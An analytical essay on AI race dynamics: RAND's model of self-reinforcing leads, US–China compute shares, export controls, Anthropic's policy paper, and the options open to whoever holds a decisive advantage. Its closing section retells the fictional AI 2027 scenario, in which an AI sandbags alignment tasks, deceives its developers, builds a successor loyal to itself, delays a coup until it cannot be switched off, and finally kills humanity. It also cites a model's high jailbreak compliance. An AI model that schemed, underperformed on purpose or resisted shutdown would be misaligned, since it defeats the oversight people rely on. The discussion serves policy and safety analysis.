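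He also describes how an explosion might end. At first, human research produces steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, the cycles get shorter and growth accelerates. When the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off near some ceiling. Invented doubling times can illustrate what would happen to a follower that stayed six months behind on the same path.

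| Phase | Doubling time | Ratio between leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | 12 months | 1.4 |
| AI takes over research | Falls from 12 months to 1 month | Rises from 1.4 towards 64 |
| Fully automated research | 1 month | 64 |
| Capability nears a ceiling | Doubling stops | Falls back towards 1 |

In this example, the follower only has to carry on to reach the ceiling about six months after the leader, which ends the leader's advantage. A leader that wanted to dominate the world would have to act before then, which supports the view that the turning point is the period when the leader has the advantage. But Ord points out that progress might stall well below the limits of intelligence, because of limits in the AI that started the process. The follower's AI might then stall at a lower level than the leader's, and the gap would remain.

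Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers estimated that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive, but says this is probably too high. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, the same model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Neither figure measures how much faster the models themselves improve, since researchers also need compute and time for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary, and warns that such an explosion could severely weaken the checks on power between states and companies.

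### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

In a February 2026 RAND report, Sytsma introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself and no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. An intelligence explosion is one route to it, but Sytsma also looks for routes that do not need one. The report's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them.

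The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's AI systems are. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, Δh, measures how much more equipment it has to run AI on. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means twice as much, 1.6 means five times and 4.6 means a hundred times. Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

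- technology: dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + βΔz
- deployment: dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)
- hardware: dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's temporary head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λx is negative, the technology gap closes as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, the gap would halve about every five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows as better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

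The other letters describe how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely teaches its developers how to improve it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). If investors respond quickly, the income gap, Δy, is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. The leader spends part of its extra income on more hardware (μ). The term with τ applies only when the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run. Hardware then limits deployment, and the technology gap depends on Δh instead of Δz, because developers learn only from systems that are running.

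To see when a lead grows, first suppose that hardware is plentiful and that λx and λz are both negative. A deployment gap of 1 supports a technology gap of β/|λx|, the level at which learning balances copying. A technology gap of 1 likewise supports a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. One trip round this loop therefore multiplies a gap by βρ/(λxλz). If that number is above 1, each gap enlarges the other. The condition for a growing lead is therefore

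βρ > λxλz.

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. If hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. A better technology raises income, income buys hardware, and hardware allows the use that improves technology. The same reasoning gives

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

Either condition can hold even while the follower steadily copies the leader's technology, which is the main difference from the earlier argument about leaks. The follower still falls further behind if deployment or investment widens the gap faster than copying narrows it.

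Sytsma describes several illustrative cases. In the "scaling wall", leads fade quickly and AI contributes little to its own improvement. In the "development flywheel", leads fade nearly as quickly, but use and improvement strongly reinforce each other. In the "stable gap", both effects are moderate. Putting his numbers into the two conditions gives the following results.

| Case | βρ | λxλz | If hardware is plentiful | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | If hardware is scarce |
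|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Lead fades | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Lead fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Lead grows | 0.01 | 0.015 | Lead fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Lead grows | 0.09 | 0.02 | Lead grows |

In the stable case, the gap shrinks only because hardware is scarce, and it takes about 32 years to halve. With enough hardware it would grow without limit. A shortage of chips can therefore protect a follower in this case, but in the flywheel case it only slows the gap's growth. Flywheel gaps double about every year if hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years if it is scarce. Because these gaps are logarithms of the ratio between leader and follower, doubling a gap squares the ratio. With scarce hardware, a leader 1.5 times as rich as its rival would be about 2.25 times as rich after four and a half years, 5 times after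 nine, and more than 25 times after thirteen and a half.

In the model, when hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot prevent it. When investment is slow and hardware is scarce, the conditions for the lead to grow are more complicated, but the same loop through income and hardware can still make it grow.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment was fast or slow. He recorded how often the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower, which would mean growing about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years.

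| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Leader becomes 100 times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about the same share of simulations with a three-month head start as with a two-year one, because the two conditions depend only on the numbers that describe feedback, not on φ, ξ or ψ. A longer head start makes a growing gap reach a factor of 100 sooner, but it cannot make a fading gap grow.

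Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion (a positive λx). Another 80 reached it through the loop between income and hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. In an online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

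He then tested responses the follower could make once the leader was five times as rich. One, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on how fast the leader can build more capacity. Another, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap in simulations that would otherwise have reached one.

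| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial worked against an intelligence explosion about a quarter of the time if it began early, and less often as the gap widened. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this conclusion better for an intelligence explosion than for the other cases, where strong denial worked about equally well at several early starting points.

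### How much the results depend on the assumptions

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not estimates of the probability that a lead in AI will become overwhelming. He sampled λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five eighths of the values were positive. Within his ranges for the other numbers, every positive value of λx makes the lead grow. His range for λx therefore guaranteed that about 62% of the simulations would diverge, out of about 79% that did. If the upper limit had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the share that diverged would probably have been nearer 58%.

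The hundredfold gap depends on this choice even more. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations would have had a positive λx, and about 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx, only about 5% did. A hundredfold gap is therefore possible in the model without an intelligence explosion, but it rarely occurs within 20 years.

The upper limit of 0.50 is based on estimates of how fast AI software is improving. Its efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement would affect the quality of technology across the economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra gain after others copied it. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down.

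This step seems questionable. A leader whose research runs four times as fast adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap each year, whereas λx adds more as the gap grows. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, where the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. Beyond that point, the model widens the gap faster than the estimate behind it implies. The constant addition would also stop once the follower automated its own research, as in the example of the two laboratories, but a positive λx keeps widening the gap for as long as the simulation runs.

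The equations also have no ceiling like the one Ord expects. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would stop growing at a very large but finite size. He also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, that it does what its operators want, and that there are no allies or other powers to take sides.

The 92.8% figure for denial comes from only about 80 simulations, because so few reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion. Against an explosion, the strongest version of the policy lowers λx by only 0.06. Most of the positive values Sytsma sampled were high enough to stay positive after that reduction, so the policy could slow most explosions but not stop them. Stronger controls might do better, but the model assumes that the follower keeps the policy going for the rest of the 20 years against a rival at least five times as rich, and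 that the leader never retaliates or finds another supplier. The model does not cover how a much poorer country could do this.

Finally, the model tracks incomes and does not include coercion. Sytsma leaves open whether a decisive economic advantage would become a military one. A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2021 review suggested that an AI system with more than half of the world's output could probably conquer the rest by force. That may be true against rivals without nuclear weapons, but it is much less certain against a nuclear power, for the reasons Fearon gives when he compares such conflicts to auctions. Still, extreme wealth would make some of the countermeasures easier to overcome. If the leader were a hundred times as rich as the follower and spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's total output on hardware each year.

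### Facts about the technology and decisions about it

If λx is positive, any lead grows, and the race is in a sense over soon after it begins. But nobody chose the value of λx, which depends mostly on how much AI helps with AI research. Which actor is slightly ahead when this feedback begins might also be partly an accident, like the side of the road on which most drivers on Arthur's island happen to start. The result would then be settled early without anyone having chosen it. Those early years would be a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense only if someone could have changed who was ahead or kept the feedback from starting.

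Other numbers in the model depend much more on what people decide. Governments and investors choose the share of income that goes into hardware (μ), and Sytsma's range for it runs from about present spending to something like wartime mobilisation. Laws and habits affect how quickly businesses adopt better AI (ρ). Even λx depends partly on policy, because secrecy and security slow down copying. Such decisions could determine whether the lead faded or grew if the true value of λx were slightly below zero, but if it were 0.4, they would mainly affect how long the gap took to become extreme.

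The bloc with the best AI does not always end up ahead. Sytsma assumes the leader starts ahead in every respect, but one country might have better models while another uses AI more widely. In the flywheel case with plentiful hardware, the equations for technology and deployment are mirror images, so the long-run result depends on the sum of the two gaps. If country A is 0.2 ahead in technology and 0.3 behind in deployment, the sum is −0.1. Country A loses its technological lead within a year, and country B pulls away. Sytsma similarly suggests that China's ability to deploy AI and build infrastructure on a large scale might give it an advantage even without the best models.

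This example also shows why early action can matter so much when leads compound. A policy that gave country A an extra 0.11 in deployment at the start would reverse the eventual result. The same policy a year later would be too weak, because the sum would by then be about −0.2. In the flywheel case with plentiful hardware, the policy needed to reverse the result doubles in size about every year. With scarce hardware, it grows by only about 17% a year, which leaves much more time to respond. If leads fade on their own, neither early nor late action makes much difference in the long run.

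A government that wanted to act early would have trouble knowing which of these situations it was in. Ord shows that nobody can use growth over a limited period to confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation behind that growth. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% does not prove that the curve is heading for infinity. He suggests that leading laboratories might have to report their generation times, especially for training new models. Sytsma would rather governments tracked how fast businesses adopt AI, how much income goes back into hardware, and how much developers learn from the systems in use.

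## What compute, laboratory leads and policy have fixed by late 2026

In late 2026 the United States is far ahead of China in computing power, but its best AI models are only some months ahead. If either lead is hard to reverse and determines who could gain a decisive strategic advantage, part of the outcome is already settled. Chip supply, the ranking of laboratories and government policy might each have settled it, but some can change much faster than others.

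### Who has the compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In May 2025 it put China's share at 15%, but that figure counted known clusters of chips, whereas the newer one uses customs records, so China's share may not have fallen.

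Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit). Anthropic probably had over a million, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but cloud customers and its other products used much of it, so its laboratory, Google DeepMind, may have had no more than OpenAI.

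Laboratories can rent compute, so their shares of it can change quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to let Anthropic, a direct competitor, use all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of xAI's total a few months earlier.

China's total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute then.

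### How quickly the shares could change

The chips that American companies already own do little to protect their lead, because total compute is growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months account for 60% of all the compute ever sold. If China received 30% of new chips for one year, its share of the total would rise from 10% to about 22%. The United States therefore keeps its lead only while it receives most of the new chips.

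China cannot yet make many of its own AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia produces 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Google's chips widen the gap. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

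Huawei's immediate obstacle is memory. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and Chinese factories have only begun to make these in quantity. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that to only about 11% in 2028. American controls also keep China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Epoch AI doubts that China will build its own before 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

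Chip factories take years to build, even for a company that can buy every machine it needs. TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Data centres take much less time. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2, in Tennessee, grew from about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to more than a million by November 2026. That increase is about as large as Huawei's expected output for the year. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 in early 2028.

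A country with access to chips can expand its compute within a year or so, while a country without access has to wait for new factories. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of compute, measured by electrical power, will rise from about 11% to about 15% by 2031. Measuring by power overstates the compute of less efficient chips, so China's share of computing capacity would probably be smaller.

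A war or blockade that closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be the greatest disruption to the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. If the factories stopped, there would be few new chips, so the countries that already had the most might keep their lead until somebody built replacements.

### How far ahead the leading models are

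Epoch AI also combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure in April 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company, and found it about eight months behind the leading models. This is consistent with the index, which gives the model 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

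The gap between closed models and the best open-weight models looks smaller. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI puts this gap at four months on average since January 2026, or eight points on the index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by roughly eight points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The same difference in ability can therefore correspond to four months or more than eight, depending on how fast the leaders were improving at the time.

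In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and finished ahead of it in Arena's text ranking, which is based on which answers people prefer. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 only seven weeks earlier, so if K3 matched it at everything, the lead had almost disappeared. But people's preferences are weak evidence of ability at hard research or hacking, and Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger flagship, Fable 5, in June.

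The lead among American models changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI found first place on the index had changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months.

This count exaggerates how often one company overtakes another, because a company's new model often replaces its own old one. On the scores that Epoch AI published, six models set new records between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. OpenAI made five of them, and Google made the other, Gemini 3 Pro. By June, though, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Fable 5 by only 161.3 points to 161.0. Each score's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide, so nobody could say with confidence which model was better. A laboratory with stronger unreleased models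 might also be further ahead than the index suggests.

### Does more compute mean better models?

Training compute is only weakly linked to the ability of individual models, so the ranking of laboratories need not be as slow to change as chip supply. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the arithmetic operations used to train four models, though Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

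| Model | Released | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 |

Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. DeepSeek matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of its compute and less than half as much as GPT-4, a far weaker model three years older.

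The link between compute and scores is stronger for whole companies, probably because a final training run uses only part of a laboratory's compute. Laboratories also need compute for experiments and for serving customers, whose payments fund the next model. Of the five American developers with the most compute, xAI probably had the least and has the lowest top score, 148.9. OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest scores and are among those with the most compute. Google is the main exception, because its laboratory may have had as much compute as OpenAI, but its best score by June was lower, at 155.1.

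Timing also explains DeepSeek's result. It arrived eight months after GPT-5, when other developers had already shown what was possible and published some of the methods, and when rivals could train on the answers of stronger models. Compute seems to matter more for reaching a level of ability first than for reaching it eight months later, which would explain how China can have about a seventh of the American compute and still be only months behind. If so, a follower can stay close as long as the leader's methods and outputs remain available, but might fall behind quickly if they did not.

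### Export controls and their reversals

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, though how strictly has changed over time. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. When the government restricted the H20 too, Nvidia sold none in China for one quarter of 2025, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. Huawei then became China's main source of new chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

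The US government later approved sales of a much better chip, the H200. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, reports that the Chinese authorities gave Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek conditional approval to buy it. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the US rule forbids exports that would divert supply from US customers but provides no method for judging when that happens. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed laws that would put American buyers first.

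The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at basic arithmetic and has more memory. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about two million, so three million H200s would more than double it. Epoch AI's October estimate of about 10% gives little sign of sales on that scale.

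The controls also leave gaps. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that the three largest American makers of chipmaking tools earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

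China's chip shortage is therefore due partly to limited manufacturing capacity and partly to US policy, which officials in Washington can reverse within months. Beijing can also tell its companies not to buy the chips that Washington allows them to have. Chip supply has already settled the race only if neither government changes its policy much.

### Anthropic's case for acting now

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, makes the best-known recent case that policy in 2026 could decide much of the outcome. It argues that if the United States and its allies act now, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in the most advanced AI. It describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of power. In one, the United States has tightened its controls, its models are one to two years ahead, and democracies set the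 rules for AI. In the other, the United States has not tightened its controls, Chinese models are a few months behind, and China wins much of the world market with cheaper systems.

The paper concludes that decisions by policymakers "this year" will determine the future of transformative AI, which puts the turning point well before anyone gains a decisive advantage. But it warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won. Anthropic expects a continuing contest over which countries have the most capable models, use them most effectively at home, supply them to the rest of the world, and stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

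These two claims are compatible if "lock in" means something weaker than permanent lock-in. Anthropic describes a lead that would last for some years and give its holder bargaining power, and it hopes the lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety. The paper does not claim that a two-year lead would let the United States dominate the world. It argues that present policy could settle who is ahead in 2028, and leaves open what the leader does and whether the lead lasts.

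Anthropic thinks the compute gap would be enough to produce a long lead if China did not have ways around it. One is smuggling, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Another is renting, since export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The third is distillation, which here means using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train a cheaper model on them.

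Anthropic cites a study that puts American compute at about 11 times China's if controls became stricter. Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China make the present ratio about seven. If the 10% includes smuggled chips and a third of China's compute is smuggled, ending all smuggling would raise the ratio to about 11. That is a real difference, but it seems modest for a policy meant to double or triple a lead of about seven months. Most of the extra lead would probably have to come from stopping distillation and overseas renting. A 24-month lead would also be much longer than any Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025, when the longest was 14 months.

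Anthropic has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendations. It competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict, and it would gain customers if governments promoted American AI abroad. It made a similar argument to investors earlier, saying that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. None of this makes the paper wrong, and independent estimates support its account of the chip shortage. Outsiders have more trouble checking how much distillation helps, because American companies with the same interest hold much of the evidence.

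The argument is also hard to refute. If Chinese models fall behind, Anthropic can credit the controls, and if they keep up, it can blame the loopholes. A Chinese laboratory that kept up without smuggled chips, rented American chips or copied answers would be a fair test, but outsiders cannot reliably tell whether one exists.

### The critics' case

Critics think the controls may strengthen China in the long run. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that scarcity has encouraged Chinese developers to make models that need little compute and to run them on Chinese chips. Some have begun to use those chips for training too. If customers elsewhere adopt these models, the centre of the industry could move towards China. The German broadcaster DW similarly reports that Chinese companies have built dozens of open models on "good enough" technology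 while American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the most advanced systems.

Another objection, from leonliao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, is that analysts should compare whole systems instead of single chips, because Huawei can link many weak chips into one powerful machine. Epoch AI accepts that Huawei competes best on whole systems. A system Huawei introduced in 2025 connects 384 chips, while a standard Nvidia rack connects 72. But linking chips does not increase the number Huawei makes, and Epoch AI's comparison of total output already multiplies the power of each chip by the number made.

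Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Anthropic points out that Beijing began investing heavily in its own chips before export controls existed, in response to the claim that the controls provoked China's chip programme.

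The disagreement depends largely on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives around 2028, as Anthropic expects, China will not have had time to build an independent chip industry, and the controls will have worked even if they speed up Chinese investment. If it arrives in the late 2030s, Huawei will have had years to use the stacked chips it plans to introduce in 2030, and the critics may be right.

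### Sticky facts and open questions

Chip supply is the hardest of these facts to change. Unless Washington permits large chip sales, China is unlikely to match American compute before 2030, so an American actor is more likely than a Chinese one to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A Chinese actor still could, because a follower with a seventh of the compute has stayed within months of the leaders, and stealing the best model could close the remaining gap.

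Which laboratory will lead is much less settled than which country will. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an American leader is 90% and that three American companies are equally likely to be that leader. The uncertainty about the country is then only 0.47 bits, while the uncertainty about the company, if the leader is American, is 1.58 bits. Chip supply has greatly reduced the uncertainty about the country, but it does little to predict which of several well-supplied American companies will be ahead in a given month.

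We cannot infer from these figures how any leader would behave. Anthropic offers some evidence that behaviour differs between countries. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But how carefully companies release products is weak evidence of what a government would do with power over the whole world. China's use of facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang is more relevant, since it shows what the Chinese government has done with AI where nobody could stop it.

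There is less evidence about how an American leader would act, partly because a company and a government would answer to different people. Even on the narrower question of which chips to sell to China, the United States went from restricting the H20 to approving the far better H200 within about a year, although its lead in compute remained large.

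## What the holder of the advantage can still choose

If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage has only one realistic course of action, earlier events have already decided the future. If it has several that lead to very different worlds, its choice among them is a turning point. The holder could do nothing with its advantage, bargain with its rivals, share its power, impose its will on everyone else, or entrench itself irreversibly. Earlier events can remove any of these options, some much more easily than others.

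### What could close each option

Doing nothing requires no preparation, and few laws or promises would forbid it. But a holder whose rivals are about to catch up must act soon or lose its advantage. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, writes on Astral Codex Ten that acting need not mean mass killing, because a superintelligence might bring about a bloodless change of regime. That makes abstaining harder for a holder with scruples, since a president who would never start a nuclear war to keep a monopoly might well approve a plan in which nobody died. A holder that abstains also leaves the choice to whoever gains the advantage next. If that will be a dictatorship in three months, doing nothing may look like the most dangerous option, whereas a holder with a ten-year lead could put off the decision.

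Bargaining also takes time and a rival that believes the offer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not abuse such an advantage. It observes that governments find a promise easier to believe if the state making it has a record of restraint. A holder that has broken agreements for twenty years may therefore find that nobody will negotiate, even if it is now sincere.

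A holder could share its power by giving other governments a vote over its AI systems, or by giving them copies. It could not take the copies back, so officials who had spent years guarding the technology from spies would probably resist handing them over. Dependence on allies would make sharing more likely. A government that needed foreign chips or electricity to build its systems might have had to promise its suppliers a share in advance, and they could stop supplying it if it broke that promise. They would lose this leverage once the holder could produce everything it needed at home.

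Laws might stop a holder from imposing its will, but existing American law would be a weak barrier. Congress has to approve a formal war, but presidents have used force without its approval by arguing that an operation was too limited to count as war, as with the air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A 1973 law requires the president to report such operations within 48 hours and end them within 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue. A disarming strike planned by a superintelligence could be over long before then. Patell and Guest point out that even a 2014 reform bill, which Congress never passed, would have covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week. An attack by hackers and drones might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

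The AI systems themselves may be a stronger barrier, because their operators would need their help. Developers already write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how a system should behave, and they train the system to follow them. If a specification required the system to respect other countries' sovereignty, and the training worked, the system would refuse a government's order to plan an invasion. This barrier therefore depends on developers' earlier decisions, which they probably made with customers mostly in mind.

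Entrenchment depends even more on training. Aschenbrenner's robotic police would never join a revolt, but someone might have trained them to refuse orders that would make one group's power permanent. Each generation of AI would also have to pass its goals on to the next one it helped build. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult, and warn that a method for making AI systems respect sovereignty forever could equally make them serve a dictator forever. Whether the holder entrenches itself therefore depends on who controls the method when it starts to work.

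If the holder is an AI system, the goals it acquired in training will already have largely determined what it chooses, however many options it has the power to take.

### A vote in October 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives a detailed example of options being lost. It tells one story up to October 2027 and then gives it two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI system, Agent-4, that does AI research better than people can. A fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

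OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often. None of this is proof. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and the government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up a two-month lead.

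The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members switching their votes would be enough to turn one ending into the other.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December, Agent-5 is advising senior officials, and the scenario describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 might already be able to carry out a coup, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off and it cares more about certain success than about speed. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems persuade both governments to replace the two systems with a new one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the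 AI systems' own goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts directly. Researchers then question isolated copies, which tell contradictory lies, and the company's leaders have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. They replace it with a weaker system that reasons in English, so people can follow it. The replacement makes AI research only about 20 times as fast, down from about 70 times with Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. The president compensates by merging the other leading American AI companies into the project, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The United States reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with systems that do what the committee wants.

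| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains the advantage | AI systems with goals that nobody intended | A committee of American executives and officials |
| Whether the holder uses it | Yes, in 2030 | Yes, and the Chinese government falls around 2030 |
| What lasting order follows | Almost everyone dies, and AI spreads through space | A world government under American control, though the committee might never give up its power |

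Much is the same in both endings. The American project starts about two months ahead, and the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the real world in 2026. The Chinese laboratory's AI has goals its makers did not intend, and deceives them. Both governments open special zones where robots build weapons and more robots, and both accept a treaty under which they replace their chips and run an AI system that their own AI systems designed. The Chinese government loses control of its country whichever way the Americans vote. Most people in the world have no say in either ending.

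The committee's vote is hardly a turning point for the Chinese leadership, which had already lost the contest because of compute and China's own training methods. But it matters as much as anything could for humanity, because it decides who gains the advantage, and that largely decides what lasting order follows. Whichever way the committee votes, someone uses the advantage.

Agent-4's goals are also the same in both endings. *AI 2027* explains that they came from training. Agent-4 began as a copy of an earlier system that OpenBrain had trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, and then spent months learning to succeed at long and difficult tasks. This rewarded habits such as writing working code and gaining knowledge and power, which gradually replaced its original character. By October, the committee could no longer choose what Agent-4 wanted, only whether to keep trusting it.

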